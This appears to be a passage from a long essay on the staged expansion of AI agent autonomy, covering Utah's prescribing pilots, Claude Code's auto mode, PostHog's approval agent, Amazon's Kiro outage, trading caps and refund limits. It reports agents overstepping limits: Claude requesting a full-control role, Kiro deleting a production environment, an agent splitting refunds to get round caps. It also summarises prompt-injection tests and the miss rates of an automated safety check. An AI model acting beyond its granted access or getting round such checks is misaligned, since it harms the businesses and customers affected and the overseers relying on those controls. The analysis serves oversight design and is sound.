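Utah set pass marks in its later agreements. Legion Health's AI renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must immediately hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Nolla Health's AI goes beyond renewals and issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, choosing from preapproved options.

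| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Pass mark for the next stage | None | Over 98% agreement | 95% agreement and no serious adverse events |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Pass mark for the next stage | None | Over 99% agreement | Same as before |
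| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |

The Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's figures in a comparison with Doctronic. Over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and over 99% on the next 1,000 allows at most nine. Doctronic's 91% rate would mean more than 20 disagreements in the first 250, so Doctronic would clearly fail if the state measured agreement the same way.

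Legion's pass mark may be too strict to meet in an honest test. If two of Doctronic's doctors would disagree about 12% of the time, an AI as good as one of them would fail. Doctors may disagree less about psychiatric renewals under narrow rules. The pass mark also gives the company little reason to identify reviewers who approve everything, so the state should plant errors in the renewals they review and require them to catch a minimum share.

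Nolla's conditions are better in some respects. According to its announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently review each of the first prescriptions and both must approve it, which is stricter than counting a case as a success when either doctor agrees. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so a rush of patients can't end them early. The state must also approve each promotion in writing. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the timing of later reviews differently, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

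The requirement of no serious adverse events adds less protection than it seems to, at least for the first promotion. Two doctors will have checked every prescription, and acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so 100 patients could easily be treated without a serious adverse event even if the AI often chose the wrong treatment. The requirement is a better test in the second stage, when the AI's choices reach patients before a doctor sees them.

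The state's January announcement of the Doctronic pilot emphasized that the AI would only renew existing prescriptions. About nine months later, Nolla started issuing new prescriptions, and by October Utah had also authorized August AI to handle refills and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor therapy plans. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Mello warned about this kind of expansion, but Nolla's AI has a much narrower job than Doctronic's and clearer conditions for promotion.

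## Coding agents: from approving each command to acting alone

A coding agent writes software, runs it and fixes what fails. It works by running commands, which can delete files, publish private code or change production, the live system that customers use. Doctronic's AI can gain authority only under its contract with Utah, but a user can usually give a coding agent more authority by changing a setting, and the vendor can do so for nearly everyone by changing the default.

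### Permission settings in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has settings that range from asking before each command to never asking:

| Setting | What happens before a command runs | Closest step |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user approves or rejects it | Approval step |
| Manual approval with exceptions | Commands that match the user's rules run immediately, and the user decides on the rest | Acting alone for some commands, approval step for others |
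| Auto mode | An automated check allows or blocks it | Acting alone, within limits |
| Permissions bypassed | Nothing | Acting alone, without those limits |

Manual approval was the original default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it led to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to maintain. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

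Auto mode is a compromise between approving each command and letting the agent act alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code automatically returns to manual approval, a small step down the permission ladder.

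The check has stopped some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The check stopped this because the role went far beyond the request.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing their default. Users who had set their own default kept it.

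For everyone else, the change moved the agent from asking for approval to acting alone. Anthropic based this decision on its own tests, not on how well the agent had done on each user's code. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### How supervision changes with experience

Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

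Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops working. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17% they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely anyone is watching.

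The most experienced users in these figures are unusually heavy users. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Approving each action is also the default, and some newcomers probably did so only because they hadn't found the setting to change it.

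The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It rose steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

### How many actions are irreversible

The same study covers a wider range of agents through Anthropic's API, the connection that other companies use to build their own products on Claude. Claude itself classified 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message:

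- 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The last figure is reassuring for a single action but less so for a long task, because at that average rate an agent that takes 250 actions would take two irreversible ones. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and can undo each edit. Sampling by action gives this work extra weight. An agent that pays refunds or writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

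People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so people tend to supervise agents least on the tasks where they have the most chances to make mistakes.

Anthropic can't link the API calls in the logs into whole sessions, so it can't see how a series of harmless actions might add up to a harmful one. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which inflates the 73% figure. But the figure would also miss any human review that customers did later, outside the log. Anthropic also can't tell whether an action was real. A stock trade in the data could be part of a simulation, and many apparent data thefts were probably security tests.

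The logs record how people supervised the agent but not how often its actions were right, which is the main gap when deciding whether to promote the agent.

### What a 97% approval rate means

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented for approval.

Anthropic sees this contrast as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a plan if they prefer another design, while they have little reason to object to a request to run a test. If 99 out of 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

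Measuring attention requires seeded errors, and Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to work out the full table:

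| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) that it missed. A person answering the same prompts would therefore have been a poor backup for the automated check.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Automation complacency would produce this pattern.

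Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept fewer prompts. The testers also had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with code they will have to repair. But given the gap between 13.6% and 89%, they would have to be several times more careful to match the check.

A more important omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. The closest figure comes from Gusto, a payroll software company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had at least one block. That suggests the check doesn't interrupt constantly, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

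Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary use.

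In another test, the outside firm Trajectory Labs placed malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, but they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so a limit of about 4% is safer. Even with permissions bypassed, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the check.

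A third test shows more about the check's weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%, but the improved check also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

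### Is growing trust evidence of reliability?

Developers have better reasons to trust an agent than many other supervisors. They can run the code and often learn within minutes whether it works, whereas a doctor may never hear what happened after a patient received a reply. A developer with 750 sessions has seen many results. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, but the two trends are consistent with people intervening less because the agent had improved.

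That explanation can't account for why the testers caught a smaller share of the planted commands as the session went on. The agent was no more reliable at the fiftieth prompt than at the first, and the planted commands were just as dangerous.

Users' settings also suggest impatience with approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) calls it "permission laundering" when people tired of approving requests give an agent far more access than it needs.

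Growing trust is probably a mixture of the two. It is reasonable evidence that the agent handles common tasks well, because users would notice repeated failures, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. A developer could work through 750 sessions without the agent ever trying to delete a production database, and still not know whether it would do so when deletion looked like a convenient fix.

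A company could test how much developers' trust in a coding agent depends on the agent's reliability. If it does depend on reliability, developers would be more likely to grant automatic approval for work that is easy to undo, and to withdraw it after a serious mistake or a move to unfamiliar code. Anthropic's published figures don't break approvals down by these factors.

Osmani recommends raising an agent's level only as evidence builds up, and lists measures that a team could record. Some, such as the share of actions approved automatically, would rise even if people had just grown careless. The rate of defects that escape review and the amount of accepted work that later needs redoing are much better measures, because careless approval can't improve them. Soei's requirement that an agent's claims of completion be checked is similar in spirit.

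### PostHog's rule for approving code changes

Software teams usually require a second person to approve a change before it joins the shared code. PostHog, which makes analytics tools for developers, lets an agent called StampHog give some of these approvals, depending mainly on the kind of change.

Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, sets out the reasoning behind PostHog's approach. It comes down to whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is cheap to undo:

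| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone | The agent does the work, but a final safety check comes before the merge |
| **Hard to check** | The agent drafts and a person judges | The agent only assists |

A PostHog engineer rewrote the software that interprets database queries and barely read the new code, because a program could check its results. Every query at PostHog passes through that software, so the new version first ran in shadow mode and then took over in stages.

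Yoon argues that the right level of autonomy doesn't depend on how good the model is. This goes further than ExxonMobil's framework, in which capability sets the maximum level. Yoon's claim seems too strong, because tests miss some errors, and if an agent makes fewer errors, fewer will get past the tests. Yoon also expects better models to be able to check more of the work that now needs human judgment, which would move tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top.

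StampHog's rule is more concrete. An engineer adds a label to a change to request its approval, and PostHog's *Stop being the code review bottleneck* lists the conditions:

1. The change has no conflicts with other code, and no reviewer has asked for corrections.
2. It contains no words from a deny list, which covers subjects such as authentication, secrets, billing and public interfaces.
3. It is under 500 lines and 20 files.
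4. A language model finds no obvious serious problem.

If a change fails any condition, StampHog refuses it or passes it to a person, usually someone who knows that part of the code. The language model can make the decision stricter but can't override the fixed conditions. StampHog can approve a change but can't merge it.

The size limit works like a value cap, but lines of code are a poor measure of possible damage. A one-line change to billing could do more harm than 400 lines of new help text, and the deny list is meant to catch the billing change. The limit also excludes more work as agents write longer changes. In one week in late May 2026, a quarter of PostHog's changes were longer than 398 lines. By mid-July, a quarter were longer than 760 lines, and those would all need a human reviewer.

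PostHog gives two figures for how often StampHog approves a change. The first article puts it at about one in three changes merged into the main code repository, or 1,600 in the latest month. PostHog's *10,000 PRs a month is easy* puts it at 20% of all changes. The two figures may be based on different totals or on different periods, which would matter because StampHog's use was growing quickly.

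### Does StampHog repeat old rubber stamps?

Before StampHog, engineers posted small changes in a chat channel and waited for approval from a colleague who often knew little about the code. To design the agent, PostHog studied past changes that reviewers had approved without asking for corrections. If those reviewers had barely looked at the changes, StampHog may apply the same low standard.

A reader raised this objection in the comments on PostHog's article and asked whether the company measures the quality of the approvals. The replies describe the deny list but include no such measurement.

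There is some indirect evidence. In June 2026, PostHog merged 4,868 changes, nine of which (0.2%) reversed earlier changes. The share was 0.4% in November 2025, when the company merged 1,126 changes. Even if StampHog had approved all nine reversed changes, they would be under 1% of a month's approvals. PostHog's main services were also available more than 99.9% of the time between late April and late July.

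But developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of reversing it. About 41% of PostHog's changes in June were fixes, nearly the same share as a year earlier. This suggests that quality hasn't collapsed, but the fixes aren't sorted by who approved the original change. PostHog could check StampHog's approvals by having an engineer review a random sample of them without knowing which changes the agent had approved.

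Vercel, a company that hosts websites, collected more evidence before letting its agent approve changes. The agent first labeled changes as low or high risk without affecting the work, and the team adjusted it for about three weeks until it met their accuracy thresholds. Engineers then saw the labels on every change and could mark them as wrong. The agent began approving low-risk changes only after that. This sequence of a shadow run, accuracy thresholds and a suggestion step is more than Utah required of Doctronic.

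Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports outcomes from another software company, Customer.io. None of the 500 changes its AI had approved had caused a production incident, and the time to merge a change had fallen from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. With a sample of that size, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about ten incidents a month at StampHog's volume of 1,600 monthly approvals.

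### VentureBeat's surveys on unreviewed production changes

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat seem to show companies rapidly losing confidence in this kind of automation. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some production changes on automated evaluation alone or were building systems to allow it within a year, compared with 75% in July.

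| Survey | Respondents | Allow or plan unreviewed changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 108 | 75% of those with agents |
| August 2026 | 140 | 56% of those with agents |

About 16% of August's respondents had no autonomous agents, which left roughly 118 people. Of these, 32% already allowed agents to make changes without human review for specific low-risk work and 24% were building toward it, for a total of 56%. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. July's sample size comes from a summary by Renascence, a consulting firm. In an earlier VentureBeat survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, two thirds of companies allowed changes without review or were building toward them.

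Chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point drop in samples this size. The proportion of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. These decision-makers were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the overall August figure. Among decision-makers, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% to 61%.

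The two surveys still aren't properly comparable. Each used a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the groups could differ in ways that job roles don't reveal. This seems likely because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is very fast for large organizations. KPMG's figures on forbidden uses of AI swung similarly. The surveys are better evidence that companies were divided in August than that they had changed their minds since July.

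Plumb also found that 61% of August respondents whose companies test AI before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. This result doesn't depend on comparing months, but it isn't a failure rate, because a company that releases hundreds of features would probably have at least one such failure even with good tests. It is still a good reason to keep a way to undo changes that automated checks have approved.

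### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows customers their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the incident on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with it. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

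Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but the engineers did not require this in this case. One senior employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a reply the same day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the problem affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorization before any action, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

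The Financial Times and Amazon also disagreed about a second incident. The newspaper reported that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool, and that Amazon had said it didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim of a second incident at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So both seem to accept that there was a second incident, but they disagree about which part of the company it affected.

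The accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon does not dispute in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that better access controls would have prevented the outage, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had not allowed it. Amazon also told the newspaper that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, but that doesn't follow, because an engineer with the same permissions might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Permissions that are safe enough for a careful person can be too broad for an agent that uses deletion as an ordinary fix.

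Two approvals could have stopped the deletion, one from the person using Kiro, in response to its prompt, and one from a peer reviewer. The employees' accounts make clear that there was no peer review. They also describe engineers letting the agent work "without intervention", but it isn't public whether the engineer had turned off Kiro's prompts or had approved the deletion without realizing what it would do. If the prompts were off, Kiro was acting alone, but if the engineer approved the deletion, Kiro was still at the approval step and the approval failed.

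Either way, nobody seems to have decided that Kiro was ready to delete production systems without a second approval. Kiro got that authority from the engineer's account. A company that records its agents' permission levels in a policy document therefore also needs to check what the agents' credentials allow.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. The review rule restored the need for a second person's approval and in effect reduced the agent's permissions for this kind of action, though it also applies to people. How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer sees. A colleague who approves access for an afternoon's work may never see the command that deletes something.

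In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had a separate series of outages, including four serious ones in one week. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times reported that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone had then deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The AI only made a suggestion, but it still contributed to an outage because the engineer acted on it.

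Accounts of what Amazon changed after the retail outages also conflict. A senior vice president wrote to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day program for 335 critical systems that requires two reviews for each change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. These accounts could all be true if the two reviews apply to every change on those systems, whether or not AI was involved.

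## Trading, refunds and claims: caps on value and volume

Amazon's new review rule depends on a colleague noticing a bad change, while a cap limits the loss even when nobody notices. Financial regulators have required caps on automated trading for years, so trading is a good place to see how they work and fail.

### What EU law requires of trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the controls that an investment firm must have. Under Article 8, the firm has to set limits before it deploys an algorithm, covering:

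- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it may build up
- the number of trading venues it sends orders to

Under the regulation's preamble, limits should be cautious and monitoring closer at this stage, even if the algorithm has already done well on another exchange. By the same logic, a shop that moved a proven refund agent to a new country would start again with low caps.

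Article 15 applies to orders for as long as the algorithm runs. Each of its controls has a rough equivalent for refunds:

| Control | What it stops | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | No refund above the price paid |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | Value cap per refund |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares | Cap on items in one refund |
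| Maximum message limit | Too many new, changed or canceled orders | Volume cap on refund requests |
| Execution throttle | Further runs of a strategy after a set number | Automatic stop after a set number of refunds |

"Volume" in the regulation means the size of one order. Only the last two controls limit how often an algorithm acts, as a volume cap does for an agent.

After the throttle stops a strategy, the strategy stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. This resembles the automatic demotion in the Digital Apprentice rule, but the trigger is a count, so the throttle works even if nobody has found an error. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once. It can override a control to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade, after the risk department has checked the order and a designated person has authorized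 it.

The regulation lets each firm choose the amounts of its own caps, so a firm could formally comply with a cap too high to have any practical effect.

These requirements still applied in February 2026, when the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains what supervisors expect. It draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, two years after a flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

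Much of ESMA's guidance is about stopping orders from bypassing a cap. Traders should not be able to override a hard limit themselves, or get past it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Trading software often splits large orders to get a better price, so the firm should check the original order, each smaller order, and their running total, in case a faulty program keeps sending more. ESMA also recommends a soft limit below the hard one, which triggers a warning that the trader can dismiss only by a deliberate action.

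These rules apply even if a trader authorizes each order, because ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chose any of the order's parameters. A program that only points out an opportunity is exempt if a person then decides on the order and places it without an algorithm. On the permission ladder, caps would therefore be compulsory for trading agents from the drafting step upward. There is also a good argument for capping a refund agent before it acts alone, because human review can fail, and the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

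### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that turned the old function on.

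When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders, with nothing to make it stop. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others.

Knight's trades collected in an account with a $2 million cap on its total position, but the cap was not connected to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the cap. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working cap could have stopped the router almost immediately.

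Only a limit on the total traded, or on the number of orders, would have caught the fault at Knight. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much, because Knight traded about 397 million shares in about 4 million trades, or roughly 100 shares each, an ordinary size.

The position of the controls also mattered. Knight checked orders at several points before they reached the router, but the router created the bad orders, and Knight had no adequate check on its output. The equivalent for a refund agent is a cap applied to the customer's request but not to the payment the agent sends.

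Senior staff saw the account filling up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, the company's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

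US rules had required brokers to have automatic limits since 2011. In its first case under those rules, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, much less than the firm's trading loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems lacked limits.

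### Four caps for a refund agent

Suppose the online shop lets its agent pay refunds of up to $50 alone, and a bad update makes it refund everyone who writes in. It pays 200 refunds an hour, and three hours pass before somebody notices:

maximum loss = value cap per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops it

That is $50 × 200 × 3 = $30,000. The $50 cap worked every time, and the shop could still lose $30,000. It needs other caps as well:

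| Cap | Example | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $50 per refund | One very large refund | Many small refunds |
| Per customer | $100 in 30 days | One large refund split into small ones | The same mistake with many customers |
| Per day | $5,000 for all customers | A sudden surge | A fault that continues for weeks |
| In total | $20,000 until a person reviews the agent | A slow fault that nobody notices | Any loss below $20,000 |

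The per-customer cap is needed because an agent can split a payment without bad intent. If a customer is owed $400 for a coffee machine and the payment system rejects the refund, the agent may look for another way to help and send eight refunds of $50. A customer who knows about the $50 limit may also ask the agent to split the refund this way. The per-customer cap limits the agent to two of these $50 refunds.

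This doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake with 600 different customers, or if one fraudster opens 600 accounts, but the daily cap does. After 100 refunds, which take half an hour at this rate, the agent has paid $5,000 and can pay no more that day. The maximum loss falls from $30,000 to $5,000, however long it takes someone to notice.

However, a daily cap resets every day. If nobody found the fault for 30 days, the shop could lose $150,000 without the agent ever exceeding the daily cap. The total cap would stop the agent after the fourth day. Its main purpose is to make somebody look at the agent's work before the agent gets another $20,000 to spend.

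These figures are the most the shop can lose, and the usual loss is much smaller. An agent that gets 8% of its refunds wrong would make about 48 mistakes in 600 refunds, costing at most $2,400. The caps are more useful against a fault that makes nearly every refund wrong, as the fault at Knight did with its orders.

A cap that is too low can block refunds that the shop owes. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle and 300 customers ask for their money on the same morning, the agent will reach its daily cap before it has paid them all. It should then drop back to the approval step rather than refuse the remaining customers. The shop would also want to know about the surge, even if every refund is correct.

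### When to reset the cap and what to count

A cap of "$5,000 a day" can apply to a calendar day or to the previous 24 hours. If the cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent that starts at 11:30 p.m. can pay out $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 by 12:30 a.m., so the shop loses $10,000 in an hour. A cap on the previous 24 hours would limit that loss to $5,000.

The shop also has to decide when a payment starts to count toward the cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the software adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero when it checks each one, so all three go through and the agent spends $6,000. Adding up requested transfers instead would block the third.

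Trading rules deal with the same problem. Article 15 requires firms to count an order toward their limits as soon as they send it, and the SEC criticized Knight partly because some of its position limits ignored outstanding orders.

A drawback of counting requests is that failed ones also use up part of the cap. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example rule for a bank that blocks transfers when the amounts requested in the past 12 hours total more than $50,000. The total includes blocked requests. As written, if the agent mistypes a $600 transfer as $60,000, the software will block that transfer and every other transfer in the same session for the next 12 hours. Counting requests is probably still safer for a bank, but someone has to be able to clear the mistake.

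### Why caps belong outside the model

A cap is reliable only if separate software checks the payment and the agent can't change that software. If the company only writes "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, the model will usually obey, but it may misread the amount, or a customer may persuade it that the rule doesn't apply. With only an instruction, the agent also can't keep an accurate running total across hundreds of conversations.

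Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a policy engine that does this and made it generally available in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent has no direct connection to its tools. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks the request against the company's rules and blocks anything that no rule permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that because the check happens outside the agent's code, it works the same way however the agent was built. AWS's security blog describes the gateway as a single checkpoint that the model can't get around.

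Writing the rules correctly is still difficult. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example where only a user named John may process refunds, up to and including $500. But the rule printed below it permits only amounts under $500, so John couldn't refund exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows why somebody should test a cap at its exact limit.

A rule like John's looks at one request at a time. It can enforce a cap per refund but can't add refunds up. For that, AWS created Dogwood, an extension of its policy language that can also use the record of what the agent has already done. The bank in the Dogwood example has five rules for its refunds and transfers:

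- Refunds may be at most $2,500, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.
- A refund over $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that charge within the last 30 minutes.
- The agent may attempt at most three refunds per account in an hour.
- Transfers may add up to at most $50,000 in 12 hours.

The second rule puts the agent on two steps of the permission ladder for the same kind of action, since it acts alone up to $500 and needs approval above that. The bank limits the running total for transfers but not for refunds, so the agent could avoid the supervisor by splitting a $1,500 refund into three of $500, and could do this again every hour. Over the eight-hour day, that would be $12,000 for one account without approval. AWS wrote these rules only to demonstrate the language, but a real bank could easily leave out the same cap.

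A more serious limitation is that the engine keeps a separate history for each session, which is a series of requests under one identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, and that the caller supplies the identifier. If the shop starts a session for each customer's conversation, a $5,000 cap on the session total wouldn't stop the faulty agent from refunding $50 to each of the 600 customers, because each session's total would be only $50. AWS confirms that the engine can't enforce a daily limit across a customer's sessions.

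When a company adds or updates one of these rules, open sessions end and new ones start counting from zero. An agent that had used $4,000 of its $5,000 limit could therefore get a full $5,000 again because someone edited an unrelated rule.

AWS has another feature that can count requests from many callers together. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains how to limit traffic from one caller or to one tool, which could serve as a volume cap. By default, the gateway lets requests through if the counting service is unavailable, and AWS advises companies not to rely on these limits alone for security. That default suits a limit meant to keep a website running smoothly, but a spending cap should block payments when the software can't check the total.

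The shop's daily and total caps therefore belong in the payment system, or in a ledger that every payment has to pass through. The policy engine is better suited to caps on single refunds and to rules such as requiring approval first. These controls don't protect a company whose agent has another way to make payments. The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, and an agent that inherits an employee's login, as Kiro did at Amazon, may be able to bypass it.

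### Signed spending limits

When an agent buys something from another company, the seller can't see the buyer's policy engine, so it needs other proof that the agent is allowed to spend the money. One way to provide this proof is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 payment and technology companies. It uses mandates, which are records of what the user has authorized, digitally signed so that any later change can be detected.

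The original version had one kind of mandate for purchases that the user approved, in which the user signed the exact items and price. It had another for purchases that the agent made alone. For these, the user signed conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent could buy when it found something that met them. The two mandates correspond closely to the approval step and acting alone.

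If a purchasing agent has a signed mandate with a $200 limit, it can't raise the limit to $2,000 without invalidating the signature. This protects the limit even when the agent is dealing with a dishonest seller. But the signature doesn't restrict how many times the agent can use the mandate, so somebody in the payment chain has to record when it has been used. Otherwise, the agent could show the same mandate to ten sellers, and the buyer might owe $2,000. A signed limit also doesn't show that a purchase was sensible, since the agent could spend the full $200 on the wrong part.

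### Allianz's food spoilage claims

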